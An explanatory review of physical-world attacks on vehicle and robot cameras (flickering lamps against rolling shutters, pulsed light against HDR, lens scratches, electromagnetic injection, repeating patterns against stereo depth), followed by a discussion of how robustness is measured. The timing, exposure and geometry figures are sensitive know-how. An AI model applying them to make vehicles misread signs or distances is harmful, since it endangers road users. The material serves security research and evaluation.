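In some attacks, the scene looks normal to people there because the false pattern forms inside the camera. A lamp that looks steady can put stripes across an image, and a scratch on a lens cover can make a car appear several metres nearer. These attacks exploit how a camera reads its rows, merges exposures, bends light, transmits signals or compares two views. Many cameras share these weaknesses, but most of the attacks must be tuned to a particular camera's exposure time, mounting or wiring.

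### Flickering light and rolling shutters

Because a rolling shutter exposes the rows of an image one after another, it records flicker as stripes. People stop noticing flicker between 50 and 90 cycles per second, so a lamp that flickers faster than this can look steady to them and still change many times within one frame.

*Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a traffic-sign camera that has 1,088 rows and starts a new one every 30 microseconds, so a frame takes about 33 milliseconds. If a lamp alternates between 1.5 milliseconds on and 1.5 milliseconds off, each cycle lasts as long as 100 row starts. The picture then contains about eleven pairs of stripes, each pair 100 rows high.

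The exposure time determines how clear the stripes are, because each row averages the light over its whole exposure. The table shows the fraction of the exposure during which this hypothetical lamp is on.

| Exposure time | Row starts during one exposure | Brightest row | Darkest row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 33 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 ms | 67 | 75% | 25% |
| 3 ms | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 ms | 133 | 62.5% | 37.5% |

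At 3 milliseconds every row collects exactly one full cycle and the stripes vanish. They return at 4 milliseconds, but only faintly.

The stripes also move from frame to frame. At 30 frames per second, a new frame starts every 33.3 milliseconds, and the lamp completes 11 1/9 cycles in that time. The extra ninth of a cycle shifts the pattern by about 11 rows, so a sign that stays in the same place in the picture has different stripes in each frame.

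Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, were the first to build an adversarial attack on this effect. They describe the picture as

I(x, y) = I_amb(x, y) + I_sig(x, y) · g(y + δ)

I_amb is the picture under ambient light alone, and I_sig is what the attacker's lamp would add at full brightness. g(y), which ranges from 0 to 1, is the lamp's average brightness while row y collects light. The offset δ is included because the attacker doesn't know when a frame begins.

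This formula is differentiable, so Sayles and colleagues could optimise the lamp's signal with ordinary gradients and did not need a proxy ISP. They used EOT to average over random offsets, viewpoints and colour errors, with the colour errors representing the camera's unknown colour processing. They did not limit the pattern's strength because people cannot see the stripes.

In tests with a phone camera, the attack made the classifier ResNet-101 label a coffee mug as perfume. It succeeded in 84 per cent of 167 photographs from varied angles at an exposure of 1/2000 of a second, and in 72 per cent of 194 photographs at 1/750 of a second. In a separate test, the attack stopped working at exposures longer than 1/250 of a second.

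The lamp can only tint whole rows of the image, which limits the patterns it can produce. Sayles and colleagues therefore chose target labels the classifier already tended towards, but the results were still uneven. In simulation, the classifier labelled the mug as perfume in 99 per cent of cases and a rifle as binoculars in only 35 per cent.

A car photographs a sign many times as it approaches, so a wrong answer that changes with every frame may look like a malfunction. Guo and colleagues designed GhostStripe to produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. It matches the lamp's cycle to the camera's frame rate so that the stripes stop rolling, and it tracks the car so that the stripes keep fitting the sign as it grows in the picture.

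The basic version, GhostStripe1, needs no contact with the car. The offset δ is constant but unknown to the attacker, who therefore cannot choose which wrong class results. GhostStripe2 lets the attacker choose it by adding a sensor on the camera's power wire to detect the start of each frame. Someone has to fit the sensor beforehand, for example during a service.

Guo and colleagues drove a car towards a stop sign at about 10 km/h in partly cloudy daylight. They used the default camera from the reference design of Apollo, Baidu's self-driving platform. The table gives average results for attackers who know the classifier's weights.

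| Method | Frames with any wrong class | Frames with one particular wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Random coloured stripes | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Earlier method of Sayles and colleagues, without timing control | 54.5% | 22.4% |
| GhostStripe1 | 81.5% | About 50% |
| GhostStripe2, fitted to one position of the car | 48.2% | 35.3% |
| GhostStripe2, with tracking | At least 89.5% in every run | 83.2% |

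The paper's headline figure, the same wrong class in up to 94 per cent of frames, comes from the best run of GhostStripe1. In a typical run, the classifier output its most common wrong class in about half the frames. The best run of GhostStripe2 reached 97 per cent. The experiment did not test how a car would respond to the classifier's output.

The longest exposure at which the attack works depends on how many rows of the image the sign covers. With this camera's focal length, a sign 75 centimetres tall covers about 150 rows at a distance of 20 metres. An exposure of 1/1000 of a second blurs the stripes over 33 rows, so several still fit on the sign. An exposure of 1/250 of a second blurs them over 133 rows, almost the whole sign. On a scale model of a road, the attack aimed at a chosen class worked at every simulated distance when the exposure was 1/750 of a second or shorter. At 1/500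 it was reliable only within the equivalent of 17.5 metres, and at 1/250 it never worked.

Guo and colleagues argue that cars need exposures shorter than 1/500 of a second anyway, to avoid motion blur. That is plausible in daylight, but daylight also makes the lamp's light harder to detect, and their attack weakened as the surroundings became brighter. In the dark, the lamp easily dominates the scene, but cameras tend to use longer exposures. The attack probably works best at light levels between these two.

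Most cameras in phones, cars and homes have this weakness because they use rolling shutters. Cameras with a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, don't have it. Guo and colleagues expect their light signal to fail on a camera with a different focal length, exposure, sensor size or mounting height, and it can follow only one car at a time. Success also depends on the sign. GhostStripe1 failed completely on the triangular yield sign when the attacker did not know the classifier's weights.

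### Pulsed light and merged exposures

Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) imaging for high-contrast scenes. They take several exposures in quick succession, long ones for the shadows and short ones for the highlights, and merge them into one frame. The merging assumes that the light stays the same throughout. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that violates this assumption with a pulsed lamp pointed at the camera.

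A pulse of light can make two exposures that a camera merges give different brightness estimates for the same pixel. A hypothetical pixel that collects 10 electrons per millisecond gathers 500 in a 50-millisecond exposure and 10 in a 1-millisecond exposure. Dividing each count by its exposure time gives the same estimate, 10 electrons per millisecond. A steady lamp raises both estimates equally because it adds light in proportion to exposure time. But a pulse that adds 2,000 electrons to the long exposure and misses the short one produces estimates of 50 and 10. Depending on its design, the merging software might average the two, discard one, or darken the whole frame to compensate for light that is no longer there.

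The attacker doesn't need to know the exposure schedule, because regular pulses will overlap the exposures unequally for many schedules. A longer exposure is more likely to catch a pulse. Domeke and colleagues confirmed in simulation that corrupting one exposure is enough to distort the merged picture. When they corrupted only the longest of three, the merged picture's brightness was off by a median of 60 per cent.

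They then tested seven real cameras indoors in low light, with the lamp two metres away. For comparison, they repeated each test with a steady light of equal measured brightness and with a lamp that flashed at random rates. The table shows the share of frames at least 80 per cent darker than in the comparison.

| Camera | Compared with steady light | Compared with random flashing |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 50.0% | 24.9% |
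| Wyze Battery Cam Pro (home surveillance) | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| Raspberry Pi Camera Module 3 | 0% | 8.0% |
| Raspberry Pi HQ Camera (no exposure merging) | 1.0% | 6.3% |
| Kodak PixPro FZ45, onn Indoor Camera, Raspberry Pi AI Camera | 0% | 0% |

On a scale from 0 to 255, the Wyze camera's median brightness was 11 with no lamp, 68 under steady light and 9 under attack. The attacked picture was only about a fifth darker than the unlit scene, so someone watching the video would see a smaller drop than the comparison with steady light suggests. Glare does not easily explain why a bright lamp would make the picture darker, though. In all ten attack trials, the pulses also caused the camera to switch on its spotlight or infrared mode, which never happened in the twenty comparison trials.

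These results show that the timing of the pulses matters, but they are weaker evidence that exposure merging is the reason. The one camera that did not merge exposures was also disturbed, with between 27 and 30 per cent of its frames losing at least half their brightness. Three of the other six cameras had no such frames. Domeke and colleagues treat the manufacturers' software as a black box and acknowledge that strong pulsed light can upset other processing steps. Switching off only exposure merging on an affected phone would be a more direct test.

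The attack also needs darkness, a short distance and a clear line of sight to the lens. On the iPhone, the median change in brightness fell from 61 levels at two metres to 13 at eight metres. Modest room lighting reduced it to about 5 levels, and in simulated daylight the effect stayed below about 8 per cent even at the closest range.

In a test on a parked car, the lamp stood three metres in front of a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver-assistance software openpilot. The area around a traffic cone usually became brighter, but in 23 per cent of frames it lost at least half its brightness. The contrast between cone and background fell by up to 91 per cent. During the pulses, openpilot's display showed no path at all, instead of marking the path ahead as blocked as it had without them.

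Some frames contained a dark horizontal band. A rolling shutter produces such bands under pulsed light whether or not the camera merges exposures, so the car test doesn't isolate the cause either. Domeke and colleagues do not expect the attack to work on cameras that capture bright and dark detail in a single exposure, for example with two light-sensitive areas in each pixel, because these cameras lack the time gap that the attack uses.

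### Scratches and stickers on the lens

Each point of an object on the lens spreads into a wide spot on the sensor, whose diameter is

c = A · |z_f − z_s| / z_s

where A is the width of the lens opening, z_f is the distance from the lens to the sensor, and z_s is the distance at which the object on the glass would come into focus. For the lens in the next experiment, c is about 2 millimetres, or hundreds of pixels, so a printed lens sticker leaves only soft blotches. Li, Schmidt and Kolter introduced such stickers in 2019 to mislead image classifiers, and other researchers later used them against object detectors.

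He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, used a scratch on the lens instead of a sticker. The scratch has almost no visible effect under ordinary light, but it scatters light from a headlight or bright reflection into a streak. Their attack, SLASH, positions the streak to mislead a network that estimates distance from a single image.

Such networks are vulnerable because a single image doesn't determine distance. A small car nearby and a large one far away can look identical, so the network estimates distance from outlines, shading and the point where an object meets the ground. A streak across the car disturbs all of these cues.

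The attacker chooses only the angle and position of each scratch. In He and colleagues' model, the streak follows the line of the scratch and is centred on the point of that line nearest to the light in the picture. As the car moves, the streak moves with its headlights, while a sticker's blotches stay in the same place in every frame. He and colleagues also argue that a mechanic who finds a printed film on a lens will know that somebody put it there, while a scratch looks like wear.

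Two scratches require choosing only four numbers, and the search needed 100 trial evaluations and no gradients. He and colleagues drew the resulting streaks into 892 frames from nuScenes, a collection of driving recordings with laser-measured distances. The table shows the change in the estimated distance to a vehicle as a percentage of the true distance. A negative number means the vehicle appeared closer.

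| Depth network | Time | Random scratches | Scratches optimised for "closer" | Scratches optimised for "farther" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonoDepth2 | Day | −3.0 | −20.3 | +14.3 |
| MonoDepth2 | Night | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
| md4all | Day | −1.1 | −15.7 | +11.5 |
| md4all | Night | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | Day | −0.6 | −9.3 | +5.0 |
| DCPI-Depth | Night | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 |

The paper's headline results, up to 32 per cent closer or 36 per cent farther, are the largest values in this table and come from two different networks. Both are changes from the network's usual estimate, which is not always accurate. At night md4all already overestimated distances by about 14 per cent, so the shift of 32 points left its estimates about 18 per cent below the true distance.

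These scratches were also optimised for the same vehicles He and colleagues tested them on, whereas a real scratch has to be in place before the other car appears. On unseen scenes with similar viewing angles and distances, the effect shrank to between 24 and 92 per cent of its original size. At night, the effect of the "closer" attack on md4all fell from 28 to 12 per cent, and that of the "farther" attack on DCPI-Depth fell from 35 to 22 per cent. Networks that detect whole vehicles in three dimensions were harder to mislead, with no average shift above 9 per cent.

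For the physical test, He and colleagues mounted two cameras one above the other, each behind a removable cover, and engraved a scratch on one cover. A car then drove towards the cameras. They had no laser measurement, so they used the distance estimate from the camera with the clean cover as the reference. The scratch had the largest effect when the car was 15 to 30 metres away, and in the strongest case it moved an estimate of 20 metres to about 26. Shifts reached about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres at night. With the car's lights off at night, the scratched cover changed the average estimate by less than 2 per cent. This is good evidence that the streak caused the shifts, rather than the damage to the cover itself.

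The direction of the error was less predictable. The engraved scratch increased md4all's distance estimates by day and reduced them at night, so an attacker who wants a particular kind of error would have to know whether the car will be driving by day or at night.

SLASH works on any camera with exposed glass, but each scratch suits one camera geometry and a limited range of distances and angles. The streak is most sensitive to the gap between the scratch and the lens. Widening that gap from 13 to 20 millimetres shortens the predicted streak by 35 per cent, while a 3 per cent error in the focal length changes its length by only 6 per cent. He and colleagues have not tested cameras behind a windscreen, where many cars carry their forward-facing camera. Windscreen glass is curved, coated and farther from the lens. Several other bright lights in the scene can defeat the attack by covering the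 car with more streaks.

### Electromagnetic interference

The cable that carries the sensor's readings to the processor also acts as an antenna. A radio signal of a suitable frequency adds a voltage to the signal in the cable, which changes the image data without any change in the light. The ISP then processes the altered readings as usual. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies found ISPs unable to remove such interference, even though noise reduction is one of their functions.

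The effect of the interference depends on the type of sensor. On charge-coupled devices (CCDs), an older design still used in scientific and industrial cameras, attackers have controlled individual pixels and could add a nonexistent car to the image. The CMOS sensors in most current cameras are harder to control, and the interference usually produces purple stripes.

Purple stripes occur when interference destroys packets of image data. The colour may come from the Bayer mosaic, in which rows of red and green filters alternate with rows of green and blue ones. The ISP assigns a colour to each reading based on its position. If one row goes missing, all later rows move up by one, so the ISP treats green readings as red or blue, and red and blue readings as green.

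Suppose a grey wall gives readings of 50 under red filters, 100 under green and 50 under blue, and white balance doubles red and blue to make all three equal. After the lost row, the ISP processes the green readings as red and blue, so it doubles them instead. Red and blue come out at 200 and green at 50, which is a strong purple. Because the interference only deletes data in this case, the purple comes from the ISP's processing. Losing a second row restores the alignment and ends the stripe.

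Zhang and colleagues found a different effect in which no packets were lost. Translucent red, green and blue bands appeared across the picture, and changing the injected signal changed their spacing. The team thinks the signal very likely alters the pixel readings before the sensor digitises them, but leaves the exact mechanism to future work. Demosaicing may explain the colours. As with moiré, a disturbance that raises the readings under red filters and lowers those under blue ones produces a reddish tint. If the disturbance gradually shifts relative to the filter mosaic, the tint will change across the picture.

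To measure the effect on object detectors, researchers displayed 93 street scenes on a screen and photographed them with and without interference. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds.

| Detector | Recall: normal / attacked | mAP: normal / attacked |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 71.9% / 51.3% | 77.5 / 63.2 |
| YOLOv8 | 75.0% / 55.5% | 79.7 / 68.4 |
| YOLOv10 | 77.4% / 60.7% | 82.0 / 67.2 |
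| YOLO11 | 70.9% / 55.0% | 77.4 / 64.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 74.2% / 73.5% | 83.2 / 79.3 |
| DETR | 74.5% / 70.2% | 72.4 / 65.7 |

The YOLO detectors missed many more objects, while Faster R-CNN was barely affected. This may be due to network size rather than design, since the four YOLO networks were the smallest versions of their families. None of the bands was optimised against a detector, so the missed detections come from general damage to the image, and the attacker cannot choose which errors occur.

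In this experiment, the antenna was only about 5 centimetres from the cable of a small camera module on a hobbyist computer. Zhang and colleagues tested one sensor. The frequency that disturbs a camera depends on its cable and circuits, so an attacker would have to find that frequency again for each design. A metal housing or a shielded cable would presumably reduce the effect.

Thermal cameras, which record heat instead of visible light, have comparable flaws. The University of Florida's *Thermal cameras used in drones and robots can be tricked* (2026) describes three flaws that surrounding heat sources can trigger, causing a drone or vehicle to miss real obstacles or detect false ones.

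### Repeating patterns and stereo cameras

A stereo camera measures distance with two lenses side by side. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two pictures, and a distant one at almost the same position. The difference, in pixels, is the disparity d, and the distance is

Z = f · b / d

where f is the focal length in pixels and b is the gap between the lenses. To find d, software takes a small piece of the left picture and looks for the most similar piece along the same row of the right one.

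Stripes make this search ambiguous. If a pattern repeats every s pixels, a piece of it looks the same after a shift of s. *DepthVanish* (2025) writes this as

C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + n·s)

where C is the mismatch at pixel x for disparity d, and n is any whole number. On a perfect pattern the correct answer and several wrong ones would tie. Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, trace the camera's weakness to pixel sampling and calibration, which can influence the result of the matching.

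When a repeating pattern gives several equally good matches, sampling can favour a wrong one. In an invented example, let f · b be 84, so that an object 4.14 metres away has a disparity of 20.3 pixels. Many matching methods first compare only whole-pixel shifts. The closest one to the correct answer is 20, which leaves the two pictures misaligned by 0.3 pixels. If the stripes on the object repeat every 10.3 pixels, a disparity of exactly 10 gives a perfect match. The calculated distance is then 84/10, or 8.4 metres, about twice the real distance.

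Calibration also changes the images by fractions of a pixel. Before matching, the software warps both pictures to correct lens distortion and line up their rows. This resamples the stripes, so two sections of the pattern that were identical in the scene no longer match exactly in the pictures. How much they differ depends on the camera.

Because distance is inversely proportional to disparity, reducing disparity changes the estimated distance more than increasing it by the same amount. In the example, losing about ten pixels of disparity adds 4.3 metres, while gaining ten would subtract only 1.4. The largest measured shifts were also outward. On the ZED2, a commercial stereo camera, Bhupathiraju and colleagues made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer.

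They also tested an Intel RealSense D435, two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks and a system that combines stereo with laser measurements. Matching algorithms have no training for an attacker to exploit, so the attack needs no adversarial optimisation, and the neural networks had a similar weakness. The attack therefore seems to depend less on one product than the others in this group do, although the error a given pattern causes still varies with the lens spacing, the resolution and the distance.

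A repeated pattern alone does not always fool stereo depth estimation. In a physical test for *DepthVanish*, a patch with a simple repeated pattern 7 metres away was measured at 7.1 metres. *DepthVanish* therefore optimises the intervals between the repeated parts. *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025) combines repeated blocks with sharp edges and a texture full of gaps. These findings can be reconciled with *Illusion of Depth* if the stripe spacing has to suit the camera's pixel grid, in which case an arbitrary spacing may have no effect. A neural network can also use the surroundings of a small patch to resolve the ambiguity created by the repetition.

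Stereo matching can also fail without stripes. The earlier attack *DoubleStar* (2021) used bright lights and lens flare to make the software match light sources that did not belong together, which created false nearby obstacles. In a test by He and colleagues, a commercial stereo camera with a scratched cover on only one lens reported a surface 2 metres away when the real one was at 21. The second lens can't independently check the first, because the camera calculates distance by comparing the images from both.

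For the driving test, Bhupathiraju and colleagues projected a pattern onto the back of a vehicle. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the pattern as similar to a checkerboard. It made part of the vehicle seem closer to the car behind than it was, and half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used self-driving framework. In the driving simulator CARLA, the attack worked at speeds of up to 40 km/h.

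The emergency braking result involved an obstacle that seemed too close. An obstacle that seems 20 metres too far away could be more dangerous because a car might brake too late, but this result is not evidence that it would. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, points out that regularly spaced objects such as fence slats can cause the same miscalculation, so neither error requires an attacker.

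## How is robustness measured across cameras and test setups?

Researchers measure robustness by running an attack under known conditions and counting the network's errors. The result depends on how much of the imaging pipeline the test includes and on what counts as an error. For example, Woo and Lee trained aerial patches with and without simulated weather. The weather made every patch weaker by one measure and stronger by another. Bagley and colleagues complain that physical tests are often unsystematic and present isolated successes, which makes it hard to compare papers.

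### What each setup includes

The table lists six common setups, roughly in order of how much of the pipeline acts on the adversarial pattern.

| Setup | What acts on the pattern | What the test cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Digital image | Only the network, plus any resizing or compression | Whether the pattern survives the light, lens, sensor and ISP |
| Simulated ISP | A software version of some processing steps | Effects of the lens, the sensor and any step the simulator lacks |
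| Perturbation added to RAW data | A real ISP | Whether the pattern could get through the lens and sensor |
| Monitor in front of a camera | A real lens, sensor and ISP | Effects of ink, surface texture and reflected light |
| Printed object | The same, plus printing, ambient light and viewing angle | Effects of motion, and how a system combines many frames |
| Moving vehicle | The same, plus motion, changing distance and the vehicle's own software | Which part of the system caused the result |

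A more complete setup can make it harder to tell why an attack failed. In a test on a moving car, the cause could be the lens, the ISP, the network or the car's use of earlier frames. Phan and colleagues added the perturbation to RAW data, which leaves out the lens but isolates the effect of the ISP.

Showing images on a monitor makes large tests practical. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) describes a dark room with a large screen, two adjustable ceiling lamps and a camera with adjustable ISO, shutter speed and aperture. This setup produced 202,000 photographs for the ImageNet-ES dataset. But a monitor emits its own light, so room lighting affects it differently than it affects a real object. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) reports that a successor dataset, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses prints for this reason and covers six lighting conditions instead of two. Neither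 dataset was designed to test attacks, but attack tests could use the same setups.

Bagley and colleagues combined the two approaches by using cardboard figures and showing the patches on a screen. They could swap patches without moving anything, so changes in pose or position could not explain differences in the patches' results. However, the setup did not include printed colours or moving people.

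Even two tests of the same type can give different results. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, photographed prints of the same 20 images with one camera and changed only the print size and the zoom. With automatic exposure, the average accuracy of 12 classifier configurations was 54 per cent for small prints, 61 per cent for small prints with more zoom, 86 per cent for large prints and 88 per cent for large prints with more zoom. None of the images contained an attack, but a test that counted every wrong label as a successful attack would report a 46 per cent success rate for the small prints without extra zoom and 12 per cent for the large prints with more zoom.

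The test conditions also affected which method scored best. On the released ImageNet-ES-Diverse photographs of these 20 images, a method that chooses the exposure based on the classifier's confidence scored 49 per cent, against 28 per cent for automatic exposure. In all four new setups, this 21-point advantage disappeared and the method scored 0.6 to 1.6 points below automatic exposure, though 20 images are too few to establish that automatic exposure is better. The new photographs were also taken with a different camera under different lighting, so print size and zoom may not fully explain the change.

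### Which errors count

For a classifier, the targeted success rate can never exceed the untargeted rate for the same pictures, since the chosen label is itself a wrong one. Neither rate allows for pictures that the network would have got wrong anyway. *AdvScene*, a method for testing patches from many viewpoints, corrects for this with the attack gain:

attack gain = failure rate with the patch − failure rate without it

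Suppose a network mislabels 40 of 100 clean pictures, and 70 of the same pictures when a patch is added. The attack gain is 30 percentage points. If the original 40 stay wrong, researchers who test only the 60 pictures that the network first got right would report a success rate of 50 per cent. Both figures are legitimate, but they are not comparable because the first is a share of all 100 pictures and the second is a share of 60.

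For detectors, the two usual measures are the attack success rate (ASR), which counts only missed objects, and average precision (AP), which also falls when the detector draws false boxes. In most of Wei and colleagues' digital tests, the two measures ranked the patches T-SEA and CAP in opposite orders.

A third option is to measure the detector's confidence directly. Woo and Lee use the average objectness reduction rate (AORR), the average fraction by which a patch lowers the detector's confidence that an object is present. AORR can rank patches differently from a count of missed objects. Suppose two cars each have a confidence of 0.9 and the detector reports any object with a confidence above 0.5. Patch A lowers the two scores to 0.05 and 0.6, an average reduction of 64 per cent, and hides one car. Patch B lowers both scores to 0.4, an average reduction of 56 per cent, and hides both cars.

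The threshold also matters. With a threshold of 0.3, patch A would still hide one car and patch B would hide none. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2021) therefore plots the share of frames with a detection across a range of thresholds, instead of choosing a single value.

### Averages, spread and worst cases

An average can hide the conditions in which an attack fails. In *R-PGA*, Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026) put printed camouflage on a 1:24 model car and took about 1,200 photographs of each pattern under three levels of light. The table shows the AP of the detector YOLOv3, so lower values mean a stronger attack. The range is the highest of the three values minus the lowest.

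| Camouflage | Strong light | Normal light | Low light | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| DTA | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| GCAC | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| RAUCA-E2E | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| ACTIVE | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| R-PGA | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

GCAC and ACTIVE perform almost equally in normal light, but GCAC barely works in low light, which a test in normal light alone would have missed. The margin also depends on which competitor is chosen for comparison. Lou and colleagues name RAUCA-E2E as the best competitor and report that R-PGA beats it by 0.061, but ACTIVE has a lower mean, and R-PGA beats it by 0.044.

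A small range can mean that an attack is consistently weak. DTA's range is smaller than R-PGA's because DTA has little effect in any light. Across the six cameras in Wei and colleagues' test, T-SEA's success rate varied by only 5 percentage points and CAP's by 10, but T-SEA hid the person in just one of 120 photographs. For an attacker who doesn't know the camera, the lowest success rate on any camera is more useful than the range. It was 90 per cent for CAP and 55 per cent for the version without an ISP model.

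### Frames and encounters

A driver-assistance system captures a traffic sign in many frames and may need to recognise it in only a few. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) therefore counts success once per encounter with a sign. An attack that hides a speed limit sign succeeds only if the car fails to display the limit as it passes the sign. Three of the four commercial vehicle models tested kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it left view.

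The same success rate per frame can correspond to very different success rates per encounter. Suppose an attack hides a sign in 90 per cent of frames, and a car needs to detect the sign only once as it approaches. If the attack hides the sign in every frame of nine approaches out of ten and in no frame of the tenth, it succeeds in 90 per cent of encounters. If it hides the sign in the first 90 per cent of frames on every approach, the car always detects the sign in the remaining frames and the attack never succeeds.

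### Reading a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix shows how attacks made for each camera perform on every other camera. In this invented example, each cell gives the percentage of pictures with any wrong label.

| Pattern made for | Tested on camera A | Tested on camera B | Tested on camera C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera A | 90 | 40 | 70 |
| Camera B | 50 | 90 | 65 |
| Camera C | 30 | 35 | 95 |
| Random pattern | 5 | 5 | 45 |

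The diagonal, from top left to bottom right, shows the results for attacks tested on the camera they were made for. Each row shows which cameras an attack works on, and each column shows which attacks work on a camera. The matrix need not be symmetric. Here 50 per cent of the attacks made for B work on A, but 40 per cent of those made for A work on B.

Camera C seems the easiest to fool partly because even a random pattern causes errors in 45 per cent of its pictures. Compared with the random pattern, attacks made for camera A raise the error rate by 35 percentage points on B but only 25 on C. Across all six pairings in which an attack made for one camera is tested on another, subtracting the random pattern's rate lowers the average from 48 to 30 per cent.

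The cells in a table may not all measure the same thing. Phan and colleagues count only the chosen label as a success on the diagonal but include other wrong labels in the remaining cells, so the drop between them understates how much of the targeted effect was lost. Transfer rates can also have different denominators. If 60 of 100 attacks fool camera A and 30 of those 60 also fool camera B, the transfer rate is 30 per cent of all attacks or 50 per cent of those that fooled camera A.

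### Twenty photographs per camera

Wei and colleagues took 20 photographs of each patch with each camera, five in each of four sessions. With so few photographs, chance has a large effect on each camera's success rate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. For a success rate p in n independent trials, the 95 per cent interval is

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

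For 19 successes in 20 photographs, the 95 per cent Wilson confidence interval for the true success rate is about 76 to 99 per cent. The interval is 53 to 89 per cent for 15 successes and 34 to 74 per cent for 11. Even 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true rate of 84 per cent.

The version of CAP without an ISP model succeeded 11, 14, 12, 15, 17 and 15 times out of 20 on the six cameras. A chi-square test can check whether these counts differ by more than chance would explain. The total is 84 out of 120, or 70 per cent, so the expected count for each camera would be 14 if all were equally vulnerable. The squared differences from 14 add up to 24, and dividing by the variance expected from chance, 20 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 4.2, gives a chi-square statistic of about 5.7.

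With six cameras, the test has 5 degrees of freedom. Chance produces a value this large about one time in three, and the value is below the usual significance threshold of 11.1. Chance could therefore explain the differences between the cameras, although the test does not show that they are equally vulnerable. Comparing only the Huawei phone (17) with the Sony camera (11) would give a nominally significant result, but these are the two most extreme of the six cameras, and some pair will usually look different by chance.

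The same calculation for AdvPatch, with 4, 7, 0, 2, 4 and 4 successes, gives about 9.5, which is also below the threshold. The test is only approximate because the counts are so low. AdvPatch's uneven results were part of the case for building CAP, but the totals alone don't firmly establish that the camera caused them. The cameras photographed the same scenes, so comparing them scene by scene might reveal a difference that the totals miss.

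Across all six cameras, full CAP succeeded 115 times out of 120, and the version without an ISP model succeeded 84 times out of 120. The gap of 26 percentage points is about 5.3 standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

These calculations treat every photograph as independent, but photographs from one session share the same light, pose and background. A common correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of photographs in a group and ρ is the correlation between them. With five photographs per camera and session and an assumed correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 20 photographs carry about as much information as seven independent ones. The gap between the two versions of CAP then shrinks to about 3.1 standard errors, still hard to attribute to chance. But if a session's conditions favoured one patch on all six cameras, the comparison would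 effectively have only four independent samples, one per session.

Video makes this problem worse. Du and colleagues recorded 4,699 frames of cars with patches on one street, which is only about three minutes of video at 25 frames per second.

Small samples remain common. In 2026, *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* used 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. Tests on vehicles tend to be smaller because each run takes a lot of effort. The commercial traffic-sign tests repeated each combination three times, more than earlier work. Even three successes in three runs, however, are compatible with a true success rate of 44 per cent.

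### One patch in a reconstructed scene

*AdvScene*, from May 2026, avoids much of this effort by moving a virtual camera through a reconstruction of a real place. It builds the scene from ordinary photographs with Gaussian splatting, which the projector attack *VIPA* also uses. It then adds a patch optimised for a single "anchor view" and renders the scene from other viewpoints without changing the patch. This gives the attack's "operational envelope", the set of viewing conditions in which it succeeds.

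To validate the method, the researchers printed patches for seven objects, including three traffic signs. They took about 305 photographs per scene and rendered a matching view for each. For comparison, they also pasted a flat, warped copy of the patch onto a render of the clean scene, as in EOT-style tests. The table shows how often a classifier gave the attacker's chosen label, in per cent.

| Distance | Viewing angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | Reconstructed scene |
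|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
| All | All | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

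At close range and steep angles, the pasted patch predicts a success rate of 60 per cent, but the real patch almost never works. The reconstruction correctly predicts this failure.

The headline figure of 99.3 per cent consistency with the real photographs overstates the match. It is 100 minus the difference between the two overall rates, so overestimates in some conditions cancel underestimates in others. With the eight conditions weighted equally, average consistency is 93.7 per cent for the reconstruction and 81.0 per cent for the pasted patch. Beyond 3 metres, the reconstruction overestimates the attack by 15 to 17 percentage points and the pasted patch is closer to the real results, so *AdvScene* bases its main conclusions on shorter distances.

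Consistency also compares overall rates, not results for individual pictures. If the patch fooled the classifier only in the first half of the photographs and only in the second half of the matching renders, consistency would be 100 per cent even though no pair had the same outcome. The share of pairs with the same outcome would be a stricter test, and it can be calculated because every photograph has a matching render.

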